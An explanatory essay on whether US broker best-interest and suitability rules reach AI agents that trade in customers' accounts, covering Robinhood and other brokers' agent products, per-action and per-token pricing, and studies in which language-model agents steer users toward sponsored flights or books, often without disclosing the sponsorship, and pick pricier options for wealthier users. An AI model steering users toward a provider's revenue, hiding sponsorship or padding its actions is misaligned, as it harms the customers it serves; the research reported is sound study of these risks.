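# Applying brokers' best-interest and suitability duties to AI agents paid per action

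## Brokers' duties to clients and the arrival of AI agents that trade

A broker is a firm that carries out securities trades for other people. In the United States, it must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that works under the SEC, supervises it day to day. Many brokers also give advice, which brings further duties. A broker may recommend only what it has reason to think suits the customer, may not recommend excessive trading, and must address the conflicts of interest that its pay creates.

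In 2026 several US brokers began letting AI agents trade in customers' accounts. An AI agent is software built on a trained model that chooses and carries out steps toward a goal its user has set. Some of the companies involved earn more when the agent takes more steps. Brokers' duties to clients date from when people gave the advice, and it is unsettled whether those duties can apply to software and, if so, whom they would bind.

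### From suitability to best interest

For most of the twentieth century, brokers made their living from commissions, which clients paid on each purchase or sale whether or not the trade helped them. A broker earned nothing by telling a retired client to leave a bond portfolio alone, but earned a commission on every trade by persuading the same client to swap the bonds for shares, and then those shares for others. Clients who rely on a broker because they know little about investing find it hard to notice when they are being sold unnecessary trades.

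Regulators let brokers keep earning commissions but wrote rules about their advice. The industry body that later became part of FINRA had a suitability rule as early as 1939, and the modern version, FINRA Rule 2111, took effect in 2012. It requires brokers to have a reasonable basis for thinking that a recommendation suits at least some investors and that it suits the particular customer, given the customer's investment profile, which includes factors such as age, finances, goals and risk tolerance. The rule also requires quantitative suitability, which means that a series of recommended trades must not be excessive taken together, even if each one looks sensible alone.

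Critics complained that suitability set a low bar because a broker could steer a client to whichever of two suitable funds paid the broker more. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered the SEC to study the gap between the standards for brokers and investment advisers, and in 2011 the SEC's staff recommended a single fiduciary standard for both. The Labor Department wrote a stricter rule for retirement accounts in 2016, but a federal appeals court struck it down two years later. The SEC then took a middle course with Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI), which it adopted on 5 June 2019, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 23-20*. The rule has applied since 30 June 2020, according to FINRA's page *SEC Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)*. That same month, FINRA amended its suitability rule, Rule 2111, so that it applies only to recommendations Reg BI doesn't cover, such as those to a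 pension fund.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation best interest*, a broker that recommends a securities trade or strategy to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest "at the time the recommendation is made", without putting its own interest first. A retail customer is a natural person who uses the recommendation mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The broker meets this general duty by meeting four narrower ones:

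- **Disclosure.** Before or when it makes the recommendation, the broker must give the customer written notice of the material facts about their relationship, including fees and any limits on what it will recommend, and about its conflicts of interest.
- **Care.** The broker must use reasonable diligence, care and skill to understand the risks, rewards and costs, and must have a reasonable basis for believing that each recommendation, and any series of them, serves this customer.
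- **Conflict of interest.** The broker must keep and enforce written policies that identify its conflicts and at least disclose them, that reduce those which tempt its individual staff, and that abolish certain incentives outright, among them sales contests tied to particular securities over a limited period.
- **Compliance.** The broker must also keep and enforce written policies designed to achieve compliance with the rule as a whole.

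The care obligation keeps almost all of the old suitability structure. It adds a requirement that the broker always consider cost, and it prohibits the broker from putting its own interests ahead of the customer's. The text lists only brokers, dealers, and natural persons associated with them as owing these duties. It does not list software or companies that merely make it.

Investment advisers work under a different law, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. An adviser sells advice itself, usually for a yearly percentage of the client's assets, and owes the client a fiduciary duty, which means acting for the client's benefit with loyalty and care. In bulletins that FINRA summarises, SEC staff write that the standards for brokers and advisers "generally yield substantially similar results" for retail investors. That is fair for a single piece of advice, but the duties last for different lengths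 of time. If a client buys a fund in January on a recommendation and loses their job in June, an adviser who manages the account has to consider whether the fund still fits, while a broker whose recommendation was sound in January generally has no duty to review it.

One important exception is that if a broker agrees to monitor an account, its silence counts as an implicit recommendation to hold, and Reg BI applies to that too. This exception matters more for software than for a person who calls twice a year, because an agent can check an account every minute.

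### How an agent comes to place an order

The model inside a trading agent is usually a large language model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The surrounding software gives the model the user's goal and a list of tools, which are commands it can call. The model picks a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer or the user steps in. Such an agent is a learned agent, meaning that training shaped its model's choices, so no written rule fully states what the model will do.

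Older automated trading mostly followed written rules, and some new products still do. The broker SoFi launched one such product, Composer, on 23 June 2026. According to Finder's *Best Agentic Trading Platforms for 2026*, Composer's AI helps a customer draft a strategy, but the live trading follows fixed rules that the customer can read and test against past prices beforehand. Someone could check those rules against the customer's circumstances before the first trade, whereas a learned agent has no such list of rules to check.

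Robinhood, a US broker with roughly 29 million customers, supplies the standing example of a learned agent at work in a brokerage account. On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026) launched what it calls agentic trading: a customer connects an AI agent from another company to a brokerage account, and the agent can place orders there without the customer's approval of each one. The first version was a beta for stocks only. (A credit card for agents that shop came out the same day.)

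Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains how a customer sets up an AI agent to trade. The customer first gives an agent such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok the address of Robinhood's server. The agent and server communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside services. The customer then logs in, opens a separate "Agentic account" and moves money into it. The agent can trade only in that account, which limits losses to the money the customer put there. However, it can read data from every account the customer holds at Robinhood, including positions, balances and order history.

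Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools for the agent in June. Most fetch information. One simulates an order and returns any warnings, one places an order, and one cancels it. A customer might ask for a portfolio with 20% in one stock and 80% in another. The agent would then look up the holdings and current prices, work out what to buy and sell, perhaps run the simulation, and place the orders. It can place them without asking first if the customer has told it to. The customer gets a phone notification for each trade and can disconnect the agent with a tap.

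Robinhood's sample instructions vary widely in how much they leave to the agent. One has the agent buy $100 of a named stock whenever its price falls by 2% or more in a day, so the customer has chosen everything except the moment of purchase. Another names no stocks and asks the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. A human broker who answered that second request with a list of companies to buy would almost certainly be making a recommendation subject to Reg BI.

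### What brokers have added since May

By July, Robinhood had added options to the product, The Information reported. Options are contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price, and they can lose their whole value. Robinhood then added crypto, and by mid-November the comparison site Finder listed stocks, options and crypto as open to agents, with futures and event contracts (bets on outcomes such as an election) still to come. Agents could not place options orders that combine several contracts.

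The larger change came on 29 September, when Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents. The feature runs inside Robinhood's own app, so customers no longer have to bring an agent from elsewhere. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user named the agent, picked one of two OpenAI models or one from Anthropic, and typed instructions in plain English. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, a standing instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly, for instance each morning or through the night. Roberts wrote that all customers would have access that week, but Robinhood described the agents as "coming soon" in its announcement, and the rollout was still under way in November.

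Robinhood said in September that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts describes these as transactions, but a price lookup also counts as a tool use, so the number of trades must be much smaller. Finder's later totals, about 200,000 customers and $1.6 billion in trades, work out to a modest sum so far, roughly $8,000 of trading per customer. A Robinhood executive told The Information in July that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research, and that others were setting agents against each other to compare results.

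Other brokers offer much the same service with different safeguards. Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, tested 14 US brokers and found that by early November seven ran their own MCP connections for agents, all launched that year. She opened a funded account at each broker and examined what it enforced regardless of what the model did.

| Broker | Approval of orders | Other limits |
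|---|---|---|
| TradeStation | Customer confirms every order | Permissions already on the account |
| Interactive Brokers | Customer submits every order by default; qualified customers can hand this over to the agent | When trading alone, the agent has only a cash-funded partition |
| Webull | Customer confirms orders sent through Webull's hosted connection; other connections can skip this | Customer can cap order size, restrict the agent to chosen securities or bar it from trading |
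| Robinhood | On by default for the built-in agent, off by default for outside agents | Separate account; no cap on order size |
| Public | For in-app agents, customer approves a strategy once and its trades then run unconfirmed | Separate account optional; no cap the customer can set |
| tastytrade | Agent must first make a trial run of the exact order, a check it can pass with nobody watching | Default cap of $50,000 on buying power |
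| Moomoo | Optional | None through a separate account; the agent trades in the main one |

Interactive Brokers' Autonomous Trading feature, launched on 21 October, requires at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks, each drafted by the AI and approved by the customer, before the agent may act alone. Inskip notes that the firm still listed the feature as planned for its US clients. These safeguards limit how much an agent can lose or how fast it can act, but none of them tests whether a trade suits the customer. A retiree could approve ten trades even if the strategy were unsuitable for them.

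### Customer, developer, deployer and broker

Four parties are involved in an agent's trade. The customer sets the goal, supplies the money and bears the loss. The developer trains the model or builds the agent. The deployer offers the agent to users and may also be the developer. The broker holds the account and carries out the order.

The same company can fill more than one of these roles. When a customer connects ChatGPT to a Robinhood account, OpenAI is both developer and deployer, and Robinhood is only the broker. With a tool such as Cursor, a programming assistant that can run on several companies' models, the firm that offers the agent may not be the one that trained the model. In Robinhood Agents, Robinhood is both broker and deployer, and OpenAI or Anthropic is the developer.

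Robinhood's support pages state that all investment decisions are the customer's when an agent places orders. Its *Put institutional power to work*, which advertises the built-in agent, also warns that Robinhood "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the third-party agents its customers authorise. According to Roberts, Robinhood regards an agent's suggestions as akin to what a customer might hear from the internet or a friend. Public said something similar about its own AI tools a year earlier, telling Axios' *Public launches AI-powered brokerage* (2025) that investment decisions stay "self directed". Public had also found that almost half of the conversations with its AI research assistant were followed by a transaction within 24 hours. This doesn't prove the assistant caused the trades, since people may consult it because they already mean to buy, but it does show that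 customers often use the assistant very close to the decision.

The label "self-directed" matters in practice, as a comparison with another Robinhood product shows. The company also runs an automated service that manages portfolios for a percentage fee, through a subsidiary registered with the SEC as an investment adviser. The service had more than 285,000 customers by late April, and the adviser owes them a fiduciary duty. If one of these customers moves the money to an agentic account and asks an agent to build and rebalance a portfolio, the agent may do much the same work, but according to Robinhood no one is giving advice.

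Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog in July 2026, doubt that customer agreements can settle this. If an agent's recommendations or trades amount to investment advice, they write, somebody must be the adviser, possibly the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to users. They think the SEC may decide who that is case by case, through enforcement. In June, a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman wrote to the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, asking for details of how the agency oversees agentic trading.

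A retired customer might ask an agent to grow her savings, turn off approvals, and lose a third of the money on options. A human broker who had recommended those trades would have to show a reasonable basis for believing they served her interests. But this customer chose only the goal and the software, not the trades. The developer built the model that chose them and may know nothing about her age or income. The deployer offered her the model. The broker, which may be the same firm as the deployer, carried out each order and says it recommended none of them. Which of these parties, if any, had a duty to make sure the trades suited her?

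## How pay per action can change what an agent does

Some companies that sell AI agents now charge for each step the agent takes, much as brokers on commission charged for each trade. The agent itself decides how many steps to take.

### Prices per action and per token

The clearest example of pay per action is Agentforce, which adds agents to the software Salesforce sells companies for keeping track of their customers. The agents answer questions and update records. On 15 May 2025, Salesforce introduced a price of $0.10 per action (Salesforce, 2025). Customers buy credits at $500 per 100,000, and each action uses 20. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* still listed the $0.10 price in August 2026, though an action during a phone call costs $0.15.

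Salesforce defines an action as any function the agent runs "to get information or perform tasks", so looking something up costs as much as changing it. In one example on the price list, a technician uses the agent to book an appointment. The agent identifies the customer, fetches the types of work on offer, fetches the free time slots, fetches them again and answers a question. These five actions cost $0.50. The second fetch may well be necessary, for instance if the customer turned down the first set of times, but the bill would be the same if the agent had searched badly.

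Salesforce had previously charged only by the conversation, at $2 each, and it presented per-action pricing as a way to match cost to value. The new price is lower for short requests. Salesforce estimates that serving a customer who asks how two products differ and then books a meeting would cost between $0.30 and $0.60, because the agent might need three to six actions. So the price of the same request can double depending on how the agent handles it.

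Companies that provide access to models mostly charge by the token, a unit of text that may be a word or part of one. The cost of a run therefore grows faster than its number of steps. In the simplest design, as *LazyAgent* (Heng, 2026) points out, the model re-reads the whole record of its earlier steps each time it picks the next one. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, a 20-step run involves reading 210,000 tokens and a 40-step run 820,000, nearly four times as many. Trimming the record or reusing earlier processing reduces this effect, but each extra step still adds to the cost.

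### Who earns what when an agent trades

Most US retail brokers no longer charge a commission on share trades, but many still earn money from them through payment for order flow. The broker sends the customer's order to a market maker, a trading firm that buys shares at slightly lower prices than it sells them for and keeps the difference. The market maker pays the broker for the order, and the customer sees no fee. In December 2020 Robinhood paid $65 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled customers about this income and had failed to get them the best prices reasonably available. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings. Payment for order flow is legal in the United States, though some brokers no longer accept it on share trades.

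Suppose a customer connects Claude to a Robinhood account, and the agent looks up 60 prices and places three orders. Robinhood can earn order-flow payments on the three orders but nothing on the look-ups. Anthropic earns nothing from the trades unless it has a deal to share the broker's revenue. The customer pays Anthropic either a flat monthly subscription or a token bill that grows with each of the 63 steps.

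| Arrangement | What the developer earns | What the broker earns |
|---|---|---|
| Outside agent, monthly subscription | A fixed fee, so extra steps are a cost | Order-flow payments on each trade, if it accepts them |
| Outside agent, billed by the token | More with every step, whether or not it leads to a trade | The same |
| Agent built into the broker's app | Whatever its contract with the broker provides | The same, less the cost of running the agent |

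With an outside agent, the company that profits from trades is separate from the company that controls the agent. With a built-in agent such as Robinhood's, the same company can do both. Robinhood can write the agent's instructions and choose its settings, and it earns money when customers trade. If it pays the model's developer by the token, it would have a financial incentive to favor an agent that spends few tokens on reasoning and trades often.

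According to *Agentic AI* (2026), automated portfolio services also earn money from funds run by affiliated companies and from "cash sweeps", which move customers' uninvested money into accounts that pay less than the market rate. A company that earns money from cash sweeps gains when an agent leaves cash idle rather than trading with it.

### A worked example of too many actions

An invented example shows how the interests of user and provider can differ. Suppose that n actions are worth n − 0.025n² dollars to the user. The first action is worth almost a dollar, and each later one is worth five cents less than the one before, because the agent does the most useful things first. At 10 cents an action, the user's surplus is 0.9n − 0.025n² dollars. It peaks at 18 actions, because the next action would be worth less than its 10-cent price, and falls to zero at 36. If each action costs the provider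 2 cents, the provider makes 8 cents on every action, however little the action achieves.

| Actions | Value to user | Bill | User's surplus | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | $9.90 | $1.80 | $8.10 | $1.44 |
| 20 | $10.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 | $1.60 |
| 24 | $9.60 | $2.40 | $7.20 | $1.92 |
| 30 | $7.50 | $3.00 | $4.50 | $2.40 |
| 36 | $3.60 | $3.60 | $0.00 | $2.88 |

When the agent takes 36 actions instead of 18, the provider's profit doubles, rising by $1.44, while the user loses $8.10. The work gets worse after the twentieth action, so the user would be better off stopping there even if further actions were free.

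Small overruns are probably the more realistic danger. Two surplus actions cost the user 10 cents out of $8.10, which few people would notice, and raise the provider's profit by 11%. A provider that went to 36 actions would soon lose its customers, since they would be paying $3.60 for $3.60 worth of work. But that threat restrains a provider only if customers can tell that something is wrong. This is hard in trading, because prices move for many reasons and someone who has lost 5% can't easily tell whether the cause was bad luck or too many trades. If the broker earns its money through order flow, the customer also has no bill to check.

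### What the user cannot check

Economists call it moral hazard when one party can act out of the other's sight and to the other's detriment. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) analysed this problem for token bills in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*. A model can build the same text from different tokens. For example, it might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", or as four. The user reads the same word either way, and only the provider knows the true count, so a provider could double the price of the word by reporting four tokens instead of two, and no one could prove it.

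Requiring providers to reveal more about how the model produced its text would help somewhat. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that this would make it computationally hard to find the highest token count that still looks plausible. But a provider can overcharge without finding the highest count, and in the researchers' tests on Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, doing so still brought in more than it cost.

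They also prove that, when the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens, the only pricing that removes the temptation is one where every way of splitting the text costs the same. Otherwise, the provider will report whichever split costs most. Single characters are themselves tokens, so the price of "Dam" must equal the prices of "D", "a" and "m" added together. If all characters have the same price, this means charging by the character. Providers would make more on some tokens than on others, but they could set the price so that their average margin stayed the same.

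Charging by the character stops a provider from misstating how long a text is, but the provider can still make the text longer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports that a provider can make a model's output more than ten times longer at several stages under its control. The answers stay almost as accurate, so users have little to complain about. The paper also presents a test for this padding that outsiders can run with ordinary access to a service. On four openly available models, the test had an average detection rate of 85.1% and raised false alarms less than 2% of the time. It flagged seven of 15 real services.

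If false alarms were as rare on real services, chance would explain fewer than one of those seven flags. A flag still doesn't prove dishonesty, because Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that lengthens the output, even one the provider believes improves the answers.

Actions are usually easier to count than tokens. Salesforce gives its customers a running record of the credits they use, and every trade shows up in the brokerage account. But according to *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), people who used OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer, received bills that did not show which actions had cost money. One user had set up usage alerts and still saw messages as short as "test" use more than 100,000 tokens.

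Even with a complete list of the agent's actions, a customer would find it hard to tell whether the agent needed to take them. The customer could see that the agent fetched the time slots twice, but would have to know how the job should have gone to say that once was enough. Clients of human brokers have the same difficulty with the trades on a monthly statement.

### How revenue reaches the agent's behaviour

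A human broker knows what a trade pays, but an AI agent has no bank account, and nobody has to tell it how its developer makes money. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) still argues that it is useful to model agents as maximising money, though it concedes that this partly conflates agents with their providers. An agent can come to behave like its provider even when no one at the company intends it.

Pay per action can lead a company to neglect waste that its agent already produces. Coding agents' more expensive runs contain many repeated views and edits of the same files, and they solve fewer tasks, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026). Heng replayed 303 requests on 154 real workflows and found that even a system that halts once it has met its goal spent 62.2% of its computing time on work unnecessary to the request. Pay need not cause this waste, but it may affect how long it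 lasts. A company paid a flat fee loses money on every useless step, so it has more reason to find and remove those steps than a company that charges for each one.

Training could also make an agent favor actions that earn its company money. Developers often train an agent by having it attempt many tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model toward whatever scored well. If a shopping agent's score depends partly on whether the user completed a purchase, attempts in which it talked a hesitant user into buying will score higher, and over many rounds the model becomes pushier. A trading agent that gets a better score when customers return to the app might learn to suggest something for them to do every morning. The engineer who picked the score may have seen it as a fair sign of success and never thought about revenue. Outsiders can seldom check for this, because they rarely see the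 scores a company trains on.

The deployer usually also gives the model a system prompt, which is a set of instructions it receives before the user's first message and that the user normally can't see. An employee might add a line asking the agent to favour partner airlines where it reasonably can, thinking this no worse than an advertisement. The model may give that line far more weight than the employee expected.

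Default settings matter too, because they determine how long the model reasons, how often it runs and whether it asks before acting. *Teaming Up with AI* recounts that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, attributed a drop in its performance on complex engineering tasks to two changes to its thinking and effort settings. The changes were meant to use fewer tokens and speed up responses. *Teaming Up with AI* interprets them as raising the provider's financial return. That fits customers on a flat monthly plan, whose token use costs the provider money, but the same changes would have reduced revenue from customers who pay by the token. For a trading agent, the comparable setting might be how often a standing instruction runs. An agent that reviews a portfolio every hour has many more occasions to trade than one that reviews it every month.

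Companies also choose which version of an agent to release, often by testing two versions on different groups of users and keeping the one with better results. If one version in the worked example averages 18 actions and another averages 20, users would probably report the same satisfaction with both, but the second would bring in 11% more revenue, so the company would release it. After a dozen such choices, the agent could be taking many more actions than it used to, although nobody asked for that. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes the same weakness in tests that travel sites run. A rise in bookings looks the same whether the new version finds travellers a better match or steers them to a worse one that pays a higher commission.

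### Experiments with sponsored recommendations

Researchers have tested hidden instructions much more than the other routes. Most of their experiments concern shopping or travel, and they measure what an agent recommends rather than how much it does.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that later work builds on, testing 23 models in April for *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. Each model played a booking assistant for a travel site. In the system prompt, the researchers told the model that some airlines paid the site a commission, and suggested but did not require that it give those airlines priority. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend an ordinary one or a sponsored one at about twice the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

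Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. All of them had received the same instructions, so a company could nearly triple its sponsored recommendations by switching from Claude 4.5 Opus to Grok 4.1 Fast. Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest lowered the rate for many of them, but with that instruction GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often exceeded 90%.

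Another part of the study tested something closer to surplus activity. When users had named a non-sponsored airline they wanted to book, GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative 88% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Across all the models, about 65% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship.

Wu and colleagues then asked what the models were responding to. They told each model the commission rate and the user's wealth, and fitted its choices to an equation:

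log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁

Here c₀ and c₁ are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, w is the user's wealth, and r is the commission rate. The number α measures the model's general leaning toward the sponsored flight, β the weight it gives to the user's loss, and γ the weight it gives to the company's gain. Most models had a strong general leaning and gave some weight to the user's loss. Their response to the commission was less consistent, though models that nearly always chose the sponsored flight could hardly choose it more often.

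In May, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) replicated this part in *Just Ask for a Table*, using 1,200 trials on one model, gpt-3.5-turbo. They report that raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points.

| Commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
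|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Most of the wealth effect lies between the first two columns. The sponsored flights in the main experiment cost at least $1,200, so a user with $500 couldn't have bought one, and the model's recommendations seem largely to reflect that. The rate rises by about 20 points from $5,000 upward. This increase can still harm users, since a rich customer gains nothing by paying double for a comparable flight.

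Once it had the instruction, this model favoured the sponsor about as much for a 1% commission as for a 20% one. A human salesperson would probably respond to the difference, so a rule that only cut the size of the commission might do less for an agent's users than for a salesperson's clients. Commissions can still cause harm, because they give the company a reason to write the instruction.

The model in that test, gpt-3.5-turbo, is old, dating from 2023, and the other OpenAI model in the replication, gpt-4o, dates from 2024. Maier and colleagues also ran the basic flight choice, without varying the commission, on ten openly available models, most of them newer. These recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026. The results depend heavily on the second model used to judge what each reply recommended.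 The average rose to 65% or 71% when a different judge read the same replies.

Users could also undo most of the effect by asking for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. The average then fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, and none of the three judges put the final figure above 2%. The leaning may be strong by default, but it seems easy to correct when users know to ask for the table.

The best-known models in Wu and colleagues' study came out in late 2025, about a year ago. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested a newer model, gpt-6-sol, in September. The model asked a simulated shopper one question about their priorities, and then a separate recommender, which had no information about sponsors, chose between two products. Telling gpt-6-sol that the platform would benefit from one of the products, while instructing it to stay helpful, changed none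 of 40 choices. When gpt-6-sol was told to ask about the sponsored product's strong point and not the rival's, the recommender chose the sponsored product 70% of the time, up from 40%. This made the outcome worse for the shopper in 12 cases and better in none.

That is weak evidence that newer models may resist a mild commercial instruction. The test was small and artificial, and the model was choosing a question rather than a product, so the result isn't comparable to Wu and colleagues' percentages. The test does show that a new model will still carry out a harmful instruction that is explicit enough.

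Recent models have shown the effect of wealth even without a sponsor. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 trials on 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents helped simulated users choose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes, and could see personal details such as finances or emails. Eight of the 13 models chose more expensive options for wealthier users when the requests were identical. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 on a flight and $284 a month on insurance. Some agents kept adjusting for wealth even after the user asked for the cheapest option. Hiding the financial details removed most of the gap.

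Nobody had given these agents a commercial goal, so a preference for more expensive options when the customer is rich isn't, on its own, evidence that revenue influenced them. It may even reflect a reasonable guess about what the user wants. Still, a company that earns a percentage of each sale would profit from this preference without having caused it, and have little reason to correct it.

These trials used simulated users. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instead had 2,012 people choose a real e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. People who used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time. The share was slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally.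 When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the share was 61.2%, with no significant difference among the five models they used, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Fewer than one in four people in the persuasion group reported noticing any bias. Adding a visible "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the share who chose sponsored books only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop. Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar in exchange for their book, and the persuaded were no more likely to accept. The experiment therefore shows that a hidden instruction can strongly redirect choices, but not that people ended up with books they valued less.

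The effect was much smaller in Liu's travel experiment. One small model wrote sales messages, taking the site's commission into account, and other models played the travellers. Compared with a plain factual description, the messages raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points when a Qwen-14B model played the traveller and by 3.5 points when Llama-3.1-8B did. Both of these models are small and dated. Liu also selected borderline offers, which the travellers were close to accepting or refusing, so the average effect across all offers would probably be lower.

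### Whether pay per action makes agents act more

No study has yet measured whether an agent takes more actions because its developer earns money on each one. The sponsorship experiments show that an agent can recommend a different option when its instructions include a company's commercial interest. Taking 20 steps when 18 would be enough is a different behaviour, and it could arise without any instruction. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (October 2026), a paper on whether heavy token use makes AI more productive, leaves the question open and says that "incentive-induced behavior requires a separate test".

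Heng came closest to such a test. Heng told a model that wrote plans for an agent that the steps would be billed in one of two ways, either for every step that was ready to run or only for steps that the request turned out to need. A model trying to save money should have written shorter plans under the first rule. Heng found no evidence that the billing rule affected how much the model planned. But the bill was the user's, so the result doesn't show how a model would respond to its developer's revenue.

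Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, varied the incentives described in the prompt over 240 runs with two models and found no detectable effect on how often they succeeded (p = 0.62). Changing how much computing power the agent received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%. Su studied rewards for the agent itself, not income for the company behind it.

Both experiments described the incentive in text to a model that had already been trained. If pay per action changes an agent's behavior through training scores, default settings or the choice between versions, the model's input need not mention money, and tests like these would not detect the effect. A better test would be to develop two versions of one agent, selecting candidates by revenue for one and by value to users for the other, and then count the actions each version takes on identical tasks.

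Salesforce may already have data on this, because it has sold the same kind of agent both by the conversation and by the action. If agents billed by the action took more steps to handle the same requests, that would be the first direct sign that this pricing encourages unnecessary steps. The comparison would have to account for customers choosing their own billing plan, since those with simple requests have the most to gain from paying by the action.

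## When existing law treats an agent or its developer as a broker

Reg BI imposes duties of disclosure, care and conflict management only when a broker, or a natural person associated with one, makes a recommendation to a retail customer. AI agents often say or do things that would count as recommendations if they came from a human broker, but the company behind the agent may not be a broker.

### What counts as a recommendation

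The SEC staff's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020) explains how to tell whether a message is a recommendation. One factor is whether someone could reasonably view it as a "call to action". The more closely a message is tailored to a particular customer or a targeted group, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. The setting doesn't matter, so a broker can make a recommendation on a golf course. The staff's answers have no legal force of their own, but they follow earlier cases and FINRA practice.

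The staff give several examples of messages that are not recommendations. A broker who describes their firm's services at a dinner party and hands over a business card has not made a recommendation. Telling a customer the annual tax limit on retirement account contributions is education. So is reminding a retired customer that the law requires a withdrawal, unless the broker also recommends which securities to sell to fund it.

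By this test, an agent does not make a recommendation when it explains what an option is, but it makes a specific and closely tailored call to action when it reads a customer's holdings, finds too much in technology shares and proposes selling $5,000 of one company to buy a bond fund. Agents connected to a brokerage account can usually see its holdings, so many of their suggestions will be tailored to the customer.

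The test is harder to apply when the customer has turned approvals off. SEC staff describe a customer as being in a position to accept or reject a recommendation, but this agent trades without proposing anything first. Under the law on human brokers, customers don't lose protection by giving up the chance to say no. In 2019 the SEC said that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account acts as an investment adviser, which brings a fiduciary duty. A broker whose own agent trades without approval might therefore face a stricter standard than Reg BI, unless the customer's instructions leave the agent little to decide.

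### Why self-directed trades fall outside the rule

Reg BI regulates the advice brokers give. When a customer picks a share and tells the broker to buy it, SEC staff treat the trade as outside the rule because the broker has given no advice. If the rule covered these trades, brokers would have to collect an investment profile from everyone who wanted to buy a share, and second-guess orders from people who had not asked for an opinion.

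The exception for self-directed accounts does not cover a broker's recommendation to open one. The SEC staff treat that as a recommendation in itself, even if the broker never advises the customer afterwards. They read "investment strategy" broadly, so that it also covers recommendations of particular account types, including accounts that allow borrowing or options trading.

The staff also discuss a case in which someone at Firm A recommends a trade to an existing customer, who then makes it through a self-directed account at Firm B. Reg BI applies to Firm A even if it earns nothing from the trade, but applies to Firm B only if the customer discusses the trade with Firm B and the reply amounts to a recommendation.

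When a customer connects Claude to a Robinhood account, Robinhood is in much the same position as Firm B. Anthropic supplies the advice, as Firm A did, but is not a broker. In the staff's example, the rule already covered the firm that gave the advice. When the advice comes from an outside agent, the rule may apply to neither company.

### The same advice from three sources

Suppose a retired customer asks for a portfolio for her savings and receives a list of five stocks. The same list could come from her broker's own agent, an outside agent she has connected to her account, or a general assistant with no link to any broker.

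| | Broker's own agent | Connected outside agent | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's part | Offers the agent and carries out the orders | Carries out the orders | None, until she places an order herself |
| Is there tailored advice? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she has described her situation |
| Does it come from a broker? | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Does Reg BI apply to the advice? | Probably | Probably not | No |

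The customer could qualify as a retail customer because she is a natural person investing her own savings. SEC staff would treat even a wealthy investor or an off-duty stockbroker the same way. But the definition also requires the recommendation to come from a broker, so she doesn't meet it when she uses the general assistant, although she needs the same protection.

The argument for applying Reg BI is strongest when the agent belongs to the broker. FINRA told its members in June 2024 that existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025). The firm concludes that brokers have no "GenAI made me do it" defence. Because Robinhood holds the customer's account, chooses the model and earns money from the order, its agents' suggestions differ from those a customer might hear from a friend, though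 the company likens the two.

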